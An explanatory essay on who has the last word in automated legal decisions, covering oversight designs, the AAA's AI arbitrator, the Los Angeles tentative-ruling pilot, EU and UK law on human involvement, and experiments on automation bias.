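# Who has the last word in automated legal decisions: human review, AI finality and the design of appeals

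## Where a human can stand in an automated legal decision

An automated legal decision is a decision about a person's rights or duties that a computer system makes, or drafts for an official or judge to adopt. Tax offices, benefit agencies, traffic authorities, courts and private arbitrators make large numbers of decisions about rights and duties, and many of these bodies now use software for part of the work. The rules of procedure determine whether a human reviews every case before the outcome takes effect, reviews a case only if somebody objects, or has no part in the decision.

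### Decisions, appeals and finality

A legal decision is one that determines what someone must do, may do or can claim, and that the authorities can enforce. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, gives the examples of granting or refusing a benefit, visa or licence, calculating someone's tax, and issuing a fine. A streaming service's choice of a viewer's next film is not a legal decision, because it doesn't change anyone's rights.

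Enforcement can be severe even for small matters. According to CJIB (2026), the agency that collects fines in the Netherlands, a driver who ignores a €100 traffic fine ends up owing €300, because the law adds 50% after the first missed deadline and doubles the new sum after the second.

A decision "at first instance" is the first decision on a matter, made by a trial judge in court or by a caseworker or a program in a benefits office. Review is any second look at that decision, whether routine or requested. An appeal is a review requested by a dissatisfied party, normally before a different and more senior decision-maker. *How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) takes the US federal courts as its model. A single judge in a district court tries the case, and the loser has a right to appeal to three judges of a circuit court. Whoever loses there can ask the nine justices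 of the Supreme Court to hear the case, but the justices can usually refuse.

Appeals also differ in how much the reviewer may change. Legal systems have standards of review, which set how wrong a first decision must be before a reviewer may replace it, and a statute can narrow the reviewer's job further. In England outside London and in Wales, independent lawyers hear motorists' appeals against penalty notices. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal's *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026) explains that these adjudicators find the facts and apply the law, but have no power to consider mitigating circumstances. A motorist with a sympathetic story but no legal defence will therefore lose, even though a human decides the appeal.

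A decision is final once no further review is available. From then on, the authorities may enforce it even if it was wrong.

### Risk scores and language models

Two kinds of system are common in legal decisions. The older kind produces a risk score. Its developers take records of past cases, such as those of defendants whom judges released before trial, and find which facts correlated with a later event, such as a missed court date. The tool gives each fact a weight, combines the weights for a new defendant, and reports a number or a label such as "high risk". A judge in a bail hearing sees the result and then decides.

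According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judging, tools like this typically use only recorded inputs, though they may apply them more consistently than judges do. A judge can also notice something about the case that no database holds. Cohen and colleagues call the extreme version of this a "broken-leg cue", a term from psychology. For example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema, but its inputs don't include the fact that the professor has just broken a leg.

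*Man and machine* gives reasons to distinguish a score's accuracy from its usefulness. A tool may predict reasonably well but no better than judges do. It may beat judges when researchers test the two separately, yet improve nothing when judges receive its score as advice. Even very good advice changes little if judges routinely ignore it.

The newer kind of system is the language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text that can read and write documents. Given a case file and the relevant rules, it can draft text in the form of a judgment, with findings, reasons and citations. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more modest system, built with court staff and judges. A default judgment is one that a court gives against a defendant who never responded, and US courts review millions of them a year.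 The assistant checks each file against a fixed list of legal requirements and gives the human reviewer a recommendation, with citations. In a test with 66 law students, it cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34% on the requirements that took the most searching through documents, compared with students working without it. Those are the best results for any requirement, and the students had more time and resources than court staff have.

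The evidence on how well such models handle harder legal questions is mixed. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026) quotes Justice Elena Kagan of the US Supreme Court, who said in 2025 that the AI model Claude had done "an exceptional job" on a very difficult point about an accused person's right to confront witnesses. The paper also cites a count of more than 1,600 cases involving AI "hallucinations", which include court decisions and other authorities that a model has made up. Neither provides an error rate, because the count is a running total with no denominator and Kagan's praise concerns a single answer.

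When a system produces a score, a human reviewer has little to inspect beyond the inputs. A drafted decision comes with reasons and sources that the reviewer can check against the file, but it also looks finished, so a busy reviewer may sign it without checking them. Psychologists define automation bias as the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it.

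### Four designs

An *AI verdict* is an outcome in a legal matter that an AI system produces, whether it takes effect at once or goes to a human first. *AI advice* is a score, recommendation or draft for a human who makes the decision. There are four possible arrangements.

| Design | Who acts first | What triggers the second look | Who acts last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human decides with AI advice, or approves each AI verdict (*review of every verdict*) | AI | Nothing; a human looks at every case before the decision takes effect | Human |
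| The AI decides and a human hears challenges (*escalation on contestation*) | AI | A challenge by an affected party | Human if someone challenges, otherwise AI |
| The AI decides and no human can change the result (*AI final say*) | AI | There is no second look at the merits | AI |
| A human decides and an AI hears challenges | Human | A challenge by an affected party | AI if someone challenges, otherwise human |

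The table simplifies the range of roles a human can have. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that regulators tend to put a human into an automated process without settling which of many possible roles the human is there to fill. The common phrase "human in the loop" can describe both of the table's first two rows. Cohen and colleagues use it for any system in which a human has some role in the final decision, so they count their own proposal, "human-on-appeal", as a way of keeping a human in the loop.

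Under UK data-protection law, as the ICO reads it, human involvement is meaningful only if it comes before the organisation applies the decision to the person, and only if the human has the authority to change it. Spot checks do not count, because they leave some decisions unchecked. In the ICO's example, a bank's software sets customers' credit limits, and staff look at a case only when a customer challenges the outcome. Cohen and colleagues would call this arrangement human-in-the-loop, but the ICO considers it wholly automated because the bank makes its decisions without meaningful human involvement.

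Classifying a decision as wholly automated still has legal consequences, though milder ones than it used to. As Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, UK law until recently prohibited such decisions when they had legal or similarly significant effects, with narrow exceptions. Since 5 February 2026, it has allowed more of them, subject to safeguards.

Under AI final say, the AI's verdict is final on the merits, meaning the substance of the dispute, such as whether the claimant qualified or the debtor owed the money. A court might still strike down the verdict for improper procedure, for example because one side never received notice, but it could not review whether the verdict was right.

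The fourth design has no well-known example in law, but it has one in baseball. Since the 2026 season, players in the North American major leagues have been able to appeal a human umpire's ball or strike call to a camera system whose decision is binding. *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), the league's own guide, sets out rules much like those of appellate procedure. Only the batter, the pitcher or the catcher may challenge, within about two seconds and without help from the bench. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the system confirms the umpire's call.

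Over the first season, the machine overturned 54% of the calls that players challenged (Blum, *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, 2026). The challenge system works partly because the league turned the question into a measurement. The strike zone is 17 inches wide and runs from 27% to 53.5% of the player's height. Few legal questions can be reduced to a measurement, and whether a tenant behaved reasonably is certainly not one of them.

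The baseball figures also show a limit of the table's last column. In the 2025 spring training trial, players challenged 2.6% of called pitches, so the umpire's call was final on more than 97% of them, even though the machine had the last word in principle.

### Legal and practical finality

When lawyers call a decision final, they usually mean *legal finality*, where no further review is open. A decision has *practical finality* when review is open but nobody uses it. Cohen and colleagues point out that having an appeal process in the courts does not guarantee that anyone will use it.

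Dutch traffic fines are a good example because the route to a human is long and the numbers are public. A 1990 law took minor traffic offences out of the criminal courts. *Evaluatie Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften* (De Wilde and Nauta, 2025), the law's first full official evaluation, describes how it works. Automatic equipment, such as speed cameras, detects most offences. The fine follows a fixed tariff that ignores the driver's circumstances, and it often goes to the vehicle's registered keeper because nobody has stopped the driver. The keeper can appeal to a public prosecutor, then a local judge, then a court of appeal. There is no court fee, but the judge will take the case only if the appellant has first paid a security deposit.

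Anyone who receives a fine therefore has access to three levels of human review. The authorities imposed nearly eight million fines in 2024, and 7,570,861 in 2025 according to Security Management's *Meer boetes voor de meeste verkeersovertredingen in 2025*. De Wilde and Nauta found that just over 6% of the fines imposed in 2023 went to a prosecutor on appeal and fewer than 1% reached a judge. The state eventually collects 93% of fines. *Rechtsstaat en Rechtsorde* (2026), a letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, gives 82.2% as the share paid on the first notice within a year. The letter does not make clear whether this is a share of all fines or only of those collected. If it is only of those collected, the share of all fines is about 73%.

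For more than nine in ten fines, no prosecutor or judge ever looks at what the camera recorded. These fines can be appealed, but in practice the machine has decided them, and they become legally final when the appeal period ends.

In the speed camera example, an enforcement officer formally imposes each fine, so the camera does not act alone in law. A speed camera also need not involve AI. The ICO distinguishes a system that evaluates a person from one that merely applies a simple rule a human set in advance, and a device that compares a speed with a limit looks more like the latter. Even so, people rarely bring in the prosecutor or the judge.

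The share of decisions that people challenge is the *contest rate*, and the share of challenged decisions that the reviewer then changes is the *overturn rate*. The two can differ widely. Dutch prosecutors annulled a third of the fines that people appealed to them, or roughly two in every hundred fines imposed. A similar share of appeals succeeded in Britain, where the Traffic Penalty Tribunal decided 21,514 appeals in 2025–26 and the motorist won 7,152. The authority did not contest 4,831 of the appeals that motorists won. Some motorists had produced evidence that the authority had not seen before, such as proof that they had sold the car, so a successful appeal does not always mean that the authority made a mistake when it issued the penalty. An overturn rate of a third also does not mean that a third of the unchallenged penalties were wrong, because people with a good case are presumably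 more likely to appeal. It is hard to know how much more likely.

Hasday (2025) treats the case for and against robot judges as a trade-off between accuracy and efficiency. If the machine is less accurate than a human judge, or if nobody knows whether it is, the question is whether the savings justify the risk. Many governments want something this trade-off leaves out. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed a right to human review of important AI decisions. An assessment of any of the four designs therefore has to consider how many wrong decisions it leaves standing, what it costs, and whether the state owes people something more, such as a hearing before another person, even if the hearing would not make the outcome more accurate.

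## Human review of every AI verdict

When a human must approve every AI verdict, nobody has to complain to reach a human, so the design avoids the trouble with Dutch traffic fines. It costs more, because somebody has to read every file, including those in which the draft is sound. It also depends on careful reading. A reviewer who has approved fifty sound drafts in a row may not read the next one closely, and the signature won't show whether they did.

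### The AAA's AI arbitrator, step by step

In arbitration, two parties agree that a private arbitrator will settle their dispute, often through a contract clause written long before the dispute arises. Courts then enforce the arbitrator's award much as they would a judgment. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit body, is a leading arbitration provider in the United States. In November 2025 it launched an "AI arbitrator". According to its launch statement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the tool was limited to two-party construction disputes decided from documents alone.

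The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), which took effect in their current form on 18 February 2026, set out the procedure. The claimant files online, agrees to use the system and pays $2,500. The respondent then has ten business days to agree as well. If the respondent refuses, the claimant gets the money back and the case goes to the association's ordinary arbitration, provided the contract allows for that. By opting in, both sides consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator will review, revise as needed and issue as the award.

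Next the parties exchange written arguments, evidence and legal authorities, with ten business days for each step. The rules allow both the AI and the human arbitrator to consider only these submissions. This removes one of the usual reasons for wanting a human, who might otherwise catch a broken-leg cue (a rare but decisive fact that the machine doesn't have). The arbitrator can contribute only a different reading of the same papers.

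The parties are the first to check the AI's work. According to the American Arbitration Association's web page *AI Arbitrator*, the AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and law, and each side confirms or corrects its summary. The AI then writes an account of the whole case with a timeline and a list of positions, and the parties send the human arbitrator their comments on it.

From this point the parties see nothing until they receive the award. The AI summarises the key issues, and the arbitrator reviews and edits the summaries. The AI then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis. After that, the AI drafts an award, and the arbitrator may "approve, edit, or rewrite" any part of it before signing. This sequence has some merit, since an arbitrator who has already corrected the summaries has had to think about the case before reading a full draft.

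After the award, a party has ten business days to request corrections of clerical or arithmetical mistakes, but the arbitrator can't reopen the merits. Courts set aside awards only on narrow grounds. For most purposes, therefore, the arbitrator's reading of the draft is the only time a human with power over the outcome checks whether the AI got the case right.

The AI also chooses the human reviewer from the AAA's national roster, using criteria the rules don't state. Either party can object to the arbitrator for bias, lack of independence or lack of diligence, and the AAA will then use the AI to appoint someone else. Selection by the AI is probably harmless if the system only matches expertise and availability, but it would be more worrying if the system ever considered how quickly arbitrators finish or how seldom they change a draft.

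### Training data and results

The AAA trained the system on its own past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler, two construction lawyers writing in Law360 (2025), put the training set at about 1,400 documents-only cases, while Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) gives more than 1,500 awards. Either number is small by the standards of language models, but the cases closely resemble those the tool was built to handle. Bates and Torres-Fowler see an obstacle to expanding the tool to other fields, because few have a comparable stock of cases that arbitrators decided without hearing a witness.

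Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's report from May, states that the tool had produced no awards as of March 2026, four months after its launch. The report attributes this partly to the requirement that both parties consent. A party that expects to lose, or that benefits from delay, has little reason to choose a faster procedure.

The AAA advertises decisions 20–25% faster and savings of 35–45%. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave nearly the same figures in October 2025 and attributed them to early testing. No award existed by March 2026, so the figures can't originally have come from completed cases, though they may still turn out to be right.

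The AAA has nonetheless extended the AI arbitrator beyond construction to commercial cases, according to its web page, but still limits it to two-party disputes decided on documents alone. It has also released a "Resolution Simulator", which gives one party a non-binding prediction of the outcome of its dispute.

A figure for how often arbitrators change the AI's drafts would be more useful than the savings or the number of cases, but neither the rules nor the AAA's FAQ page gives one. The law firm Travers Smith has said that parties would be interested to know, case by case, whether the human confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. At present they can't tell from the award, because they never see the draft.

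The AAA's descriptions of the human's job vary. The *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), in force at the launch, described it as "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" the AI's decision. The AAA added "revising as needed" in February 2026, although the arbitrator had always been free to rewrite the draft. That same month, in a post about its video series, *AI Arbitrator* (2026), it called the future of arbitration "AI-led and human-guided". On its web page, however, it promises "100% Human Judgment" and describes the AI as a tool for summary and analysis. The difference might change the award, because an arbitrator who takes the rules literally will start from the AI's decision and look for reasons to change it, while one who takes the web page literally will start from the dispute and use the AI's text as an aid.

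### Tentative rulings in Los Angeles

Public courts have begun trying something similar. In California's civil courts, a judge often issues a tentative ruling before the hearing on a motion, so the parties know how the judge is inclined to decide and can argue against it. In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court, the largest trial court in the country, began testing a tool from the startup Learned Hand that can help write these rulings. About six civil judges had access at first, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), which relays reporting by the Los Angeles Times.

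The Los Angeles County Superior Court announced its pilot of the AI tool in March. Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool* (2026) reports that the tool provides summaries, research, analysis and drafting help, and links every output to the source material in the case file. It also reports that the court's leaders stressed that the tool would not replace judicial decision-making. Riverside County is testing the tool too. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) found that judges were using it mainly in civil cases, but CalMatters also obtained documents that raise the possibility of its use in criminal cases.

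The two schemes withhold different information from the parties. In the AAA's procedure, both sides know that an AI wrote the draft, but neither may read it. In Los Angeles, the parties can read the tentative ruling and attack it at the hearing, but CalMatters warns that they won't know whether the court used AI in their case. The Los Angeles arrangement has an advantage in catching errors, because the losing side's lawyer has every reason to check the tentative ruling line by line. But if the court disclosed that a language model had helped to write it, that lawyer might look for different errors, such as an invented authority.

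### What the law counts as human involvement

European data-protection law has had to distinguish real human decisions from nominal ones for some time. Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by statute, though under Article 22(3) the person can usually still contest the result. If "solely" is read literally, a decision falls outside the article when one employee clicks "approve".

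The EU's data-protection authorities rejected that reading early, in guidelines adopted in 2018. They wrote that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight has to be meaningful, not a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The UK regulator's draft guidance takes a similar approach.

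The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the idea in April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud, and it argued that a specialist team had investigated before each deactivation. The court was not persuaded that the team's role was much more than symbolic. Uber's staff had not spoken with the drivers, and Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the staff had. In the companion ruling, the court ordered Ola to explain how it used the fraud scores and earnings profiles that its software assigned to drivers.

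In the Uber case, the company had human reviewers and a procedure for them to follow, but it lost because it could not show what they had contributed. An organisation that relies on human review to avoid Article 22 therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers did, and a logged approval is weak evidence.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held in its SCHUFA ruling (case C-634/21) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated how likely a person was to repay a debt and sent the score to a lender, which refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

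The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender didn't know how the score worked. SCHUFA did know, but wouldn't have to explain it.

It is less certain how far the ruling applies to courts and arbitration. It concerned a score that one company passed to another, and an AI draft passed to an arbitrator within one institution may not leave the same gap. The "draws strongly" test is also hard to apply when the AI's drafts are good. An arbitrator who works through every document might agree with the AI in 98 cases out of 100 because the AI was right in 98. A colleague who signs without reading will agree even more often. It would be hard to tell the two apart by comparing only their decisions with the AI's output, but the Amsterdam court's questions about what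 the staff knew and did would quickly show the difference.

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. It classes AI as high-risk if a court uses it to help research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, including arbitration, are also high-risk, as are many systems for deciding on public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Unusually for a statute, the article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the machine. A separate article requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training,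 authority and support.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted that year, moved the date for such high-risk uses to December 2027. Even then, Article 14 will set no minimum for the share of errors a reviewer should catch, and a reviewer who knows about a bias can still be influenced by it.

### The conditions of real review

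The legal tests and the two American schemes suggest that a reviewer needs time, access to the file, competence, authority to depart from the draft, and freedom from any penalty for departing. The law is most explicit about competence and authority, and much less explicit about time and penalties, which are probably where review most often fails.

The deadline and the fee both limit the time an arbitrator can spend on review. The AAA's award is due five business days after the parties' deadline for comments, and the order of the steps suggests that most of the arbitrator's work falls in that week. That may be ample for a small dispute decided on documents. But the $2,500 filing cost has to cover both the AAA's administrative fees and the arbitrator's pay. If an arbitrator charged $400 an hour, the whole sum would buy about six hours, even if the AAA kept none of it. Six hours is enough to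 check a draft against a modest file, but may not be enough to find that the draft rests on a misreading of the contract and then write a new award.

Access to the file means being able to read the evidence itself and not just the AI's account of it. The new tools make it easy to check the evidence they cite. The AAA's drafts come with citations to the record, and the Los Angeles tool links its outputs to the case file, so a reviewer can confirm in seconds that a quoted clause exists. But links don't reveal omissions. A reviewer who follows every link in a draft will still miss a relevant letter on page 212 if the AI left it out. Finding the letter requires reading the file, which is the work the system was supposed to save. The parties' comments on the AI's summaries are a partial remedy, because the side that the letter helps will presumably complain if the summary omits it.

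A competent reviewer has to know the law and the trade, as arbitrators on a construction panel generally do. The reviewer also has to know how the system tends to go wrong, since a language model's mistakes differ in pattern from a junior lawyer's, and its wording may not signal doubt the way an unsure junior lawyer's usually does. The AAA at least recognises this second requirement, because it gives arbitrators on these cases special training in reviewing AI-generated analyses.

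The AAA's arbitrator can rewrite the AI's entire draft award. A benefits caseworker may have less authority. If the caseworker can approve a draft alone but needs a supervisor's signature to change it, the authority to depart from the draft belongs to the supervisor, who hasn't read the file.

The penalties for overriding an AI verdict are rarely written down. An office may require a written justification for each override and none for each approval, so that agreeing takes ten seconds and disagreeing takes half an hour. It may also count cases closed per day. An official who wrongly overrides the system will have to answer for it personally, while one who wrongly follows it can blame the software. No AAA rule punishes an arbitrator for rewriting a draft, but if the fee is flat, the extra work is unpaid, and the savings that the AAA advertises depend on rewrites being uncommon. Asking for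 short reasons for approvals as well as changes could reduce the imbalance, as could having reviewers note their provisional view before they open the draft.

Even when all five conditions hold, outsiders may be unable to tell. Bates and Torres-Fowler expect losing parties to challenge AI-assisted awards on the ground that the human didn't exercise independent judgment. Under the AAA's rules, such a party has agreed not to call the arbitrator to testify, has never seen the draft, and can obtain only those case documents that the AAA considers neither privileged nor confidential. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* nevertheless reports an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award for overreliance on AI, and raises the question of how anyone would detect overreliance in an award without a glaring fault such as an invented citation. According to Bloomberg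 Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, California has moved closer to becoming the first state to prohibit arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. That prohibition would face the same difficulty, because it could be enforced only where delegation could be proved.

Publishing the override rate would help, but a low rate can mean either that the drafts are good or that reviewers aren't reading them. Planting errors is a better test. Airports do this with baggage screeners, adding images of weapons to the X-rays of harmless bags and recording who notices. A court could use closed cases, mixing faulty drafts with sound ones and counting how many faults reviewers catch and how many sound drafts they wrongly change.

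Review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more drafts than they spoil. In an invented example, an AI gets 5 drafts in 100 wrong, and a reviewer corrects half of the bad drafts but mistakenly changes 3% of the good ones. The reviewer removes 2.5 errors and adds 2.85, so the reviewed decisions are slightly worse than the drafts. If the AI gets 20 in 100 wrong, the same reviewer removes 10 errors and adds 2.4, a large improvement. A more accurate AI leaves fewer bad drafts to correct and more good ones that could be spoiled, so the reviewer has to become more restrained to be useful, and at some point may do more good by leaving the drafts alone.

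### Are judges suited to the job?

Judges are arguably better able than most people to review AI verdicts. They have long put their names to text that others drafted, a point Rob Oftring Jr., the Los Angeles court's chief spokesman, made in remarks carried by Briefly's news digest *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. Oftring said research attorneys and law clerks already summarise, research and draft for judges without supplanting the judge's independent role. Appellate judges also spend their careers examining other people's decisions for error. Judges must give reasons in public, and they seem to have more authority to override a verdict than other reviewers and less risk of being penalised for it, since, unlike caseworkers, they have no line manager counting overrides.

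The comparison with clerks is limited because a judge can more easily learn when to distrust a clerk. After a year of working together, the judge knows where the clerk is careless, and can ask why a case is missing from a memo. A clerk who made up a precedent would soon be dismissed. A judge can also ask a language model to explain its draft, but the explanation may be plausible and have little to do with how the model reached the draft. The next version of the software may also have different weaknesses, so some of what the judge has learned about the old one would no longer apply.

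The comparison with appeals has a different flaw, which is that an appellate judge has help finding errors. The losing side sets out what it believes are the mistakes in a brief, and the other side answers. Most of the skill in appellate review lies in choosing between two arguments about a text. The AAA's arbitrator reviews a draft without criticism from either side, because neither has been allowed to read it. The Los Angeles judge gets that criticism at the hearing, but only after issuing the tentative ruling, and may by then be attached to it.

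In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) warns of a slower harm. If the AI identifies the issues, weighs the evidence and writes the reasons, arbitrators may turn from independent adjudicators into reviewers of algorithmic output, and their reasoning may become validation of a result already reached. Gorer also warns of a two-tier system, in which people deliberate at length over large disputes while AI decides small ones. Courts adopt these tools because judges have too much to read, and overloaded judges are also the most likely to trust a clean draft. Experiments on how far legal professionals actually defer to AI have produced mixed results.

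### Does human oversight excuse bad systems?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, objects to this whole design. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies from various governments. Some restricted decisions based "solely" on automation, some insisted that officials keep their discretion, and some required human input to be "meaningful". Green argued that all of them depend on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong and correct it, which the evidence suggests they can't do reliably.

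Green also argues that oversight rules are harmful as well as ineffective, because they can legitimise flawed systems without fixing the flaws. A rule that permits a risky system as long as a human supervises it gives the agency a reason to buy a system it might otherwise have had to reject, and gives the public a reason not to worry. When the system then harms somebody, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker who approved the output.

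Green would put the burden on the institution instead. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the agency's case.

One could reply that Green has shown only that badly designed review fails. If the problem is the unsettled role that Crootof and her co-authors describe, giving the reviewer a specific job and the means to do it can fix it. The default-judgment assistant that Worledge and colleagues built offers some support for this, because it gave the reviewer narrow questions and errors fell. But their experiment compared people who had the tool with people who didn't, and overall results could have improved even if reviewers accepted many of the tool's own mistakes.

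The reply answers the first half of Green's argument better than the second. Better design may well make reviewers more effective, and Green's account doesn't rule that out. But good review is slow, and the institution that decides how much time reviewers get is usually the one that bought the system to save time. An agency can meet every formal condition at launch, then double the caseload two years later without changing its policy. Detecting this would require repeated testing, with results that someone outside the agency can see.

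Green's demand for evidence before adoption is also easier to meet during a pilot than after it. Only a handful of judges are involved at the start, so Los Angeles could have some of them decide a set of old motions from the briefs alone and others decide the same motions with the AI's drafts, including a few the court knew were wrong. The test would take some judicial time, which the court is short of.

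## Experiments on whether reviewers defer to AI

Green's argument against oversight policies depends on the claim that people can't reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong. Researchers have tested this mainly by giving members of the public criminal cases to judge, showing them advice from a computer, and recording how their answers change. The results conflict, partly because studies use the term "automation bias" to mean different things.

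### Automation bias and similar effects

Strictly speaking, a reviewer shows automation bias only by following an output that other available information would have shown to be wrong. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) describe two kinds of resulting error: omission errors, in which people fail to notice that the system has gone wrong, and commission errors, in which they follow it without considering contradictory information. For example, a caseworker makes a commission error by refusing a benefit on the software's recommendation without considering proof of eligibility in the file.

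A reviewer shows automation bias only if they follow a wrong output when something in the file pointed the other way. Following a correct output doesn't count, even if the reviewer does it without thinking. Legal writing can define the term more loosely. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) equates the automation bias in the EU's AI Act with excessive reliance on algorithmic outputs, which leaves open how much reliance is excessive.

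Heavy reliance on AI is sometimes reasonable. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run on judges, this time with a GPT language model. The model reached the legally correct outcome in 100% of cases, and the judges in 52%. On that task, a judge who copied the model every time would have made no legal errors. Unlike many disputes, though, the task had a known correct answer.

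Deference means giving weight to a decision because of who or what made it. Anchoring is a different effect, in which the first figure a person sees pulls their later estimate towards it, and it can happen even when the person has no respect for the figure's source. A judge who would have put a defendant's risk at 40% might say 55% after seeing a score of 80%, even while rejecting that score as too high.

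In selective adherence, people follow advice that fits a prejudice and discount advice that doesn't. Officials who do this may look independent because they often override the system.

### Why a high agreement rate proves little

Suppose an official decides 100 benefit claims, granting or refusing each one. Working alone, the official would have reached the AI's result in 85 of them. With the AI's result on the screen, the official matches it in 97. The AI can therefore account for at most 12 decisions, a net figure because the official may also have moved away from the AI's result in one or two claims.

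An agreement rate of 97% doesn't show how much harm the advice did, because that depends on how many of those 12 AI outputs were wrong. If all 12 were right, the advice prevented 12 mistakes, and if all 12 were wrong, it caused 12. If six were right and six wrong, the official makes as many mistakes as without the advice, but they affect different claimants.

The rate at which officials depart from the AI limits how many of its errors they can have corrected. If an official departs from the AI in only 3 files and an audit finds that the AI got 10 wrong, the official left at least 7 errors uncorrected. The official might have made some of those mistakes without the AI, and automation bias can explain only the others.

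Two other measures are more informative. The first is the switch rate, the share of answers that people change after seeing the AI's answer, which requires researchers to record an answer beforehand. The second compares people's accuracy when the AI is wrong with the accuracy of people who judge the same cases without it. Researchers also need to report accuracy when the AI is right, because a reviewer who rejected every output would score perfectly on a test made up only of AI errors.

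### Small shifts towards a risk score

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, recruited 103 people in the United States who had reported serving on a jury. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. The participant then saw a computer program's prediction, with a note that the program was right for 68% of defendants, and answered again.

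Agreement with the program rose from 71.7% to 77.3%, so most of the final agreement came from answers that already matched the program's. Participants changed only 390 of their 5,150 answers (7.6%), 340 towards the program and 50 away from it. When they had first disagreed with the program, they switched to its answer less than a quarter of the time.

The switches raised accuracy slightly, from 60.2% to 61.6%, which was still below the program's 68%. Because each answer was a yes or a no, every switch either corrected a mistake or created one, and the rise implies roughly 230 corrections and 160 new mistakes. These participants would have been more accurate if they had relied on the program more.

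Participants were also more likely to switch when the program predicted no further crime (8.45%) than when it predicted further crime (5.7%). Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had expected this because they thought the presumption of innocence was strong in the wider culture.

In follow-up experiments with 20 people per condition, the researchers tried to increase reliance on the program. Telling participants after each case what the defendant had really done made no difference, and neither did paying them for correct predictions. Paying them to agree with the program roughly doubled the share of answers they changed. The stronger version of that payment also raised their accuracy to 64.5%, because the program was more accurate than they were. Rewarding an office's staff for agreeing with software would presumably also make them agree more with bad software.

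The design may understate how much advice changes people's answers. Participants could see their first answer while giving the second, and some may have stuck to it to avoid contradicting themselves.

### Judging guilt before or after the AI

Grgić-Hlača and her co-authors used a real prediction model and did not control where it made mistakes. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) introduced the mistakes deliberately. They modelled their task on RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalonia to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. An official sees the system's assessment and then confirms or modifies it. The researchers wanted to know whether people would judge better if they had to commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's assessment.

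In the first experiment, 150 members of the public in Spain each judged three criminal cases: a homicide, a threat and a trespass. Each case came with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, though two did so less clearly. A fictitious AI then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the AI was.

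One group of 76 saw the AI's rating first and confirmed or modified it, then gave their own judgment after the rating had left the screen. The other 74 gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's rating and confirming or modifying it. People in both groups could answer high, medium or low.

The second experiment had 260 participants, all Spanish speakers from several countries, and used nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. The researchers dropped the ambiguous statements, leaving five clear ones per case, and asked participants for their own judgments on a scale from 0 to 100.

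| Result | AI's rating first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, AI wrong: own judgment correct | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Experiment 1, AI wrong: correct when confirming or modifying | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Experiment 1, AI wrong: accepted the AI's rating | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Experiment 1, AI right: own judgment correct in both cases | 63.2% | 35.1% |
| Experiment 2, AI wrong: correct in all three cases when confirming or modifying | 29.5% | 31.3% |
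| Experiment 2, AI wrong: accepted the AI's rating at least once | 24.2% | 21.1% |

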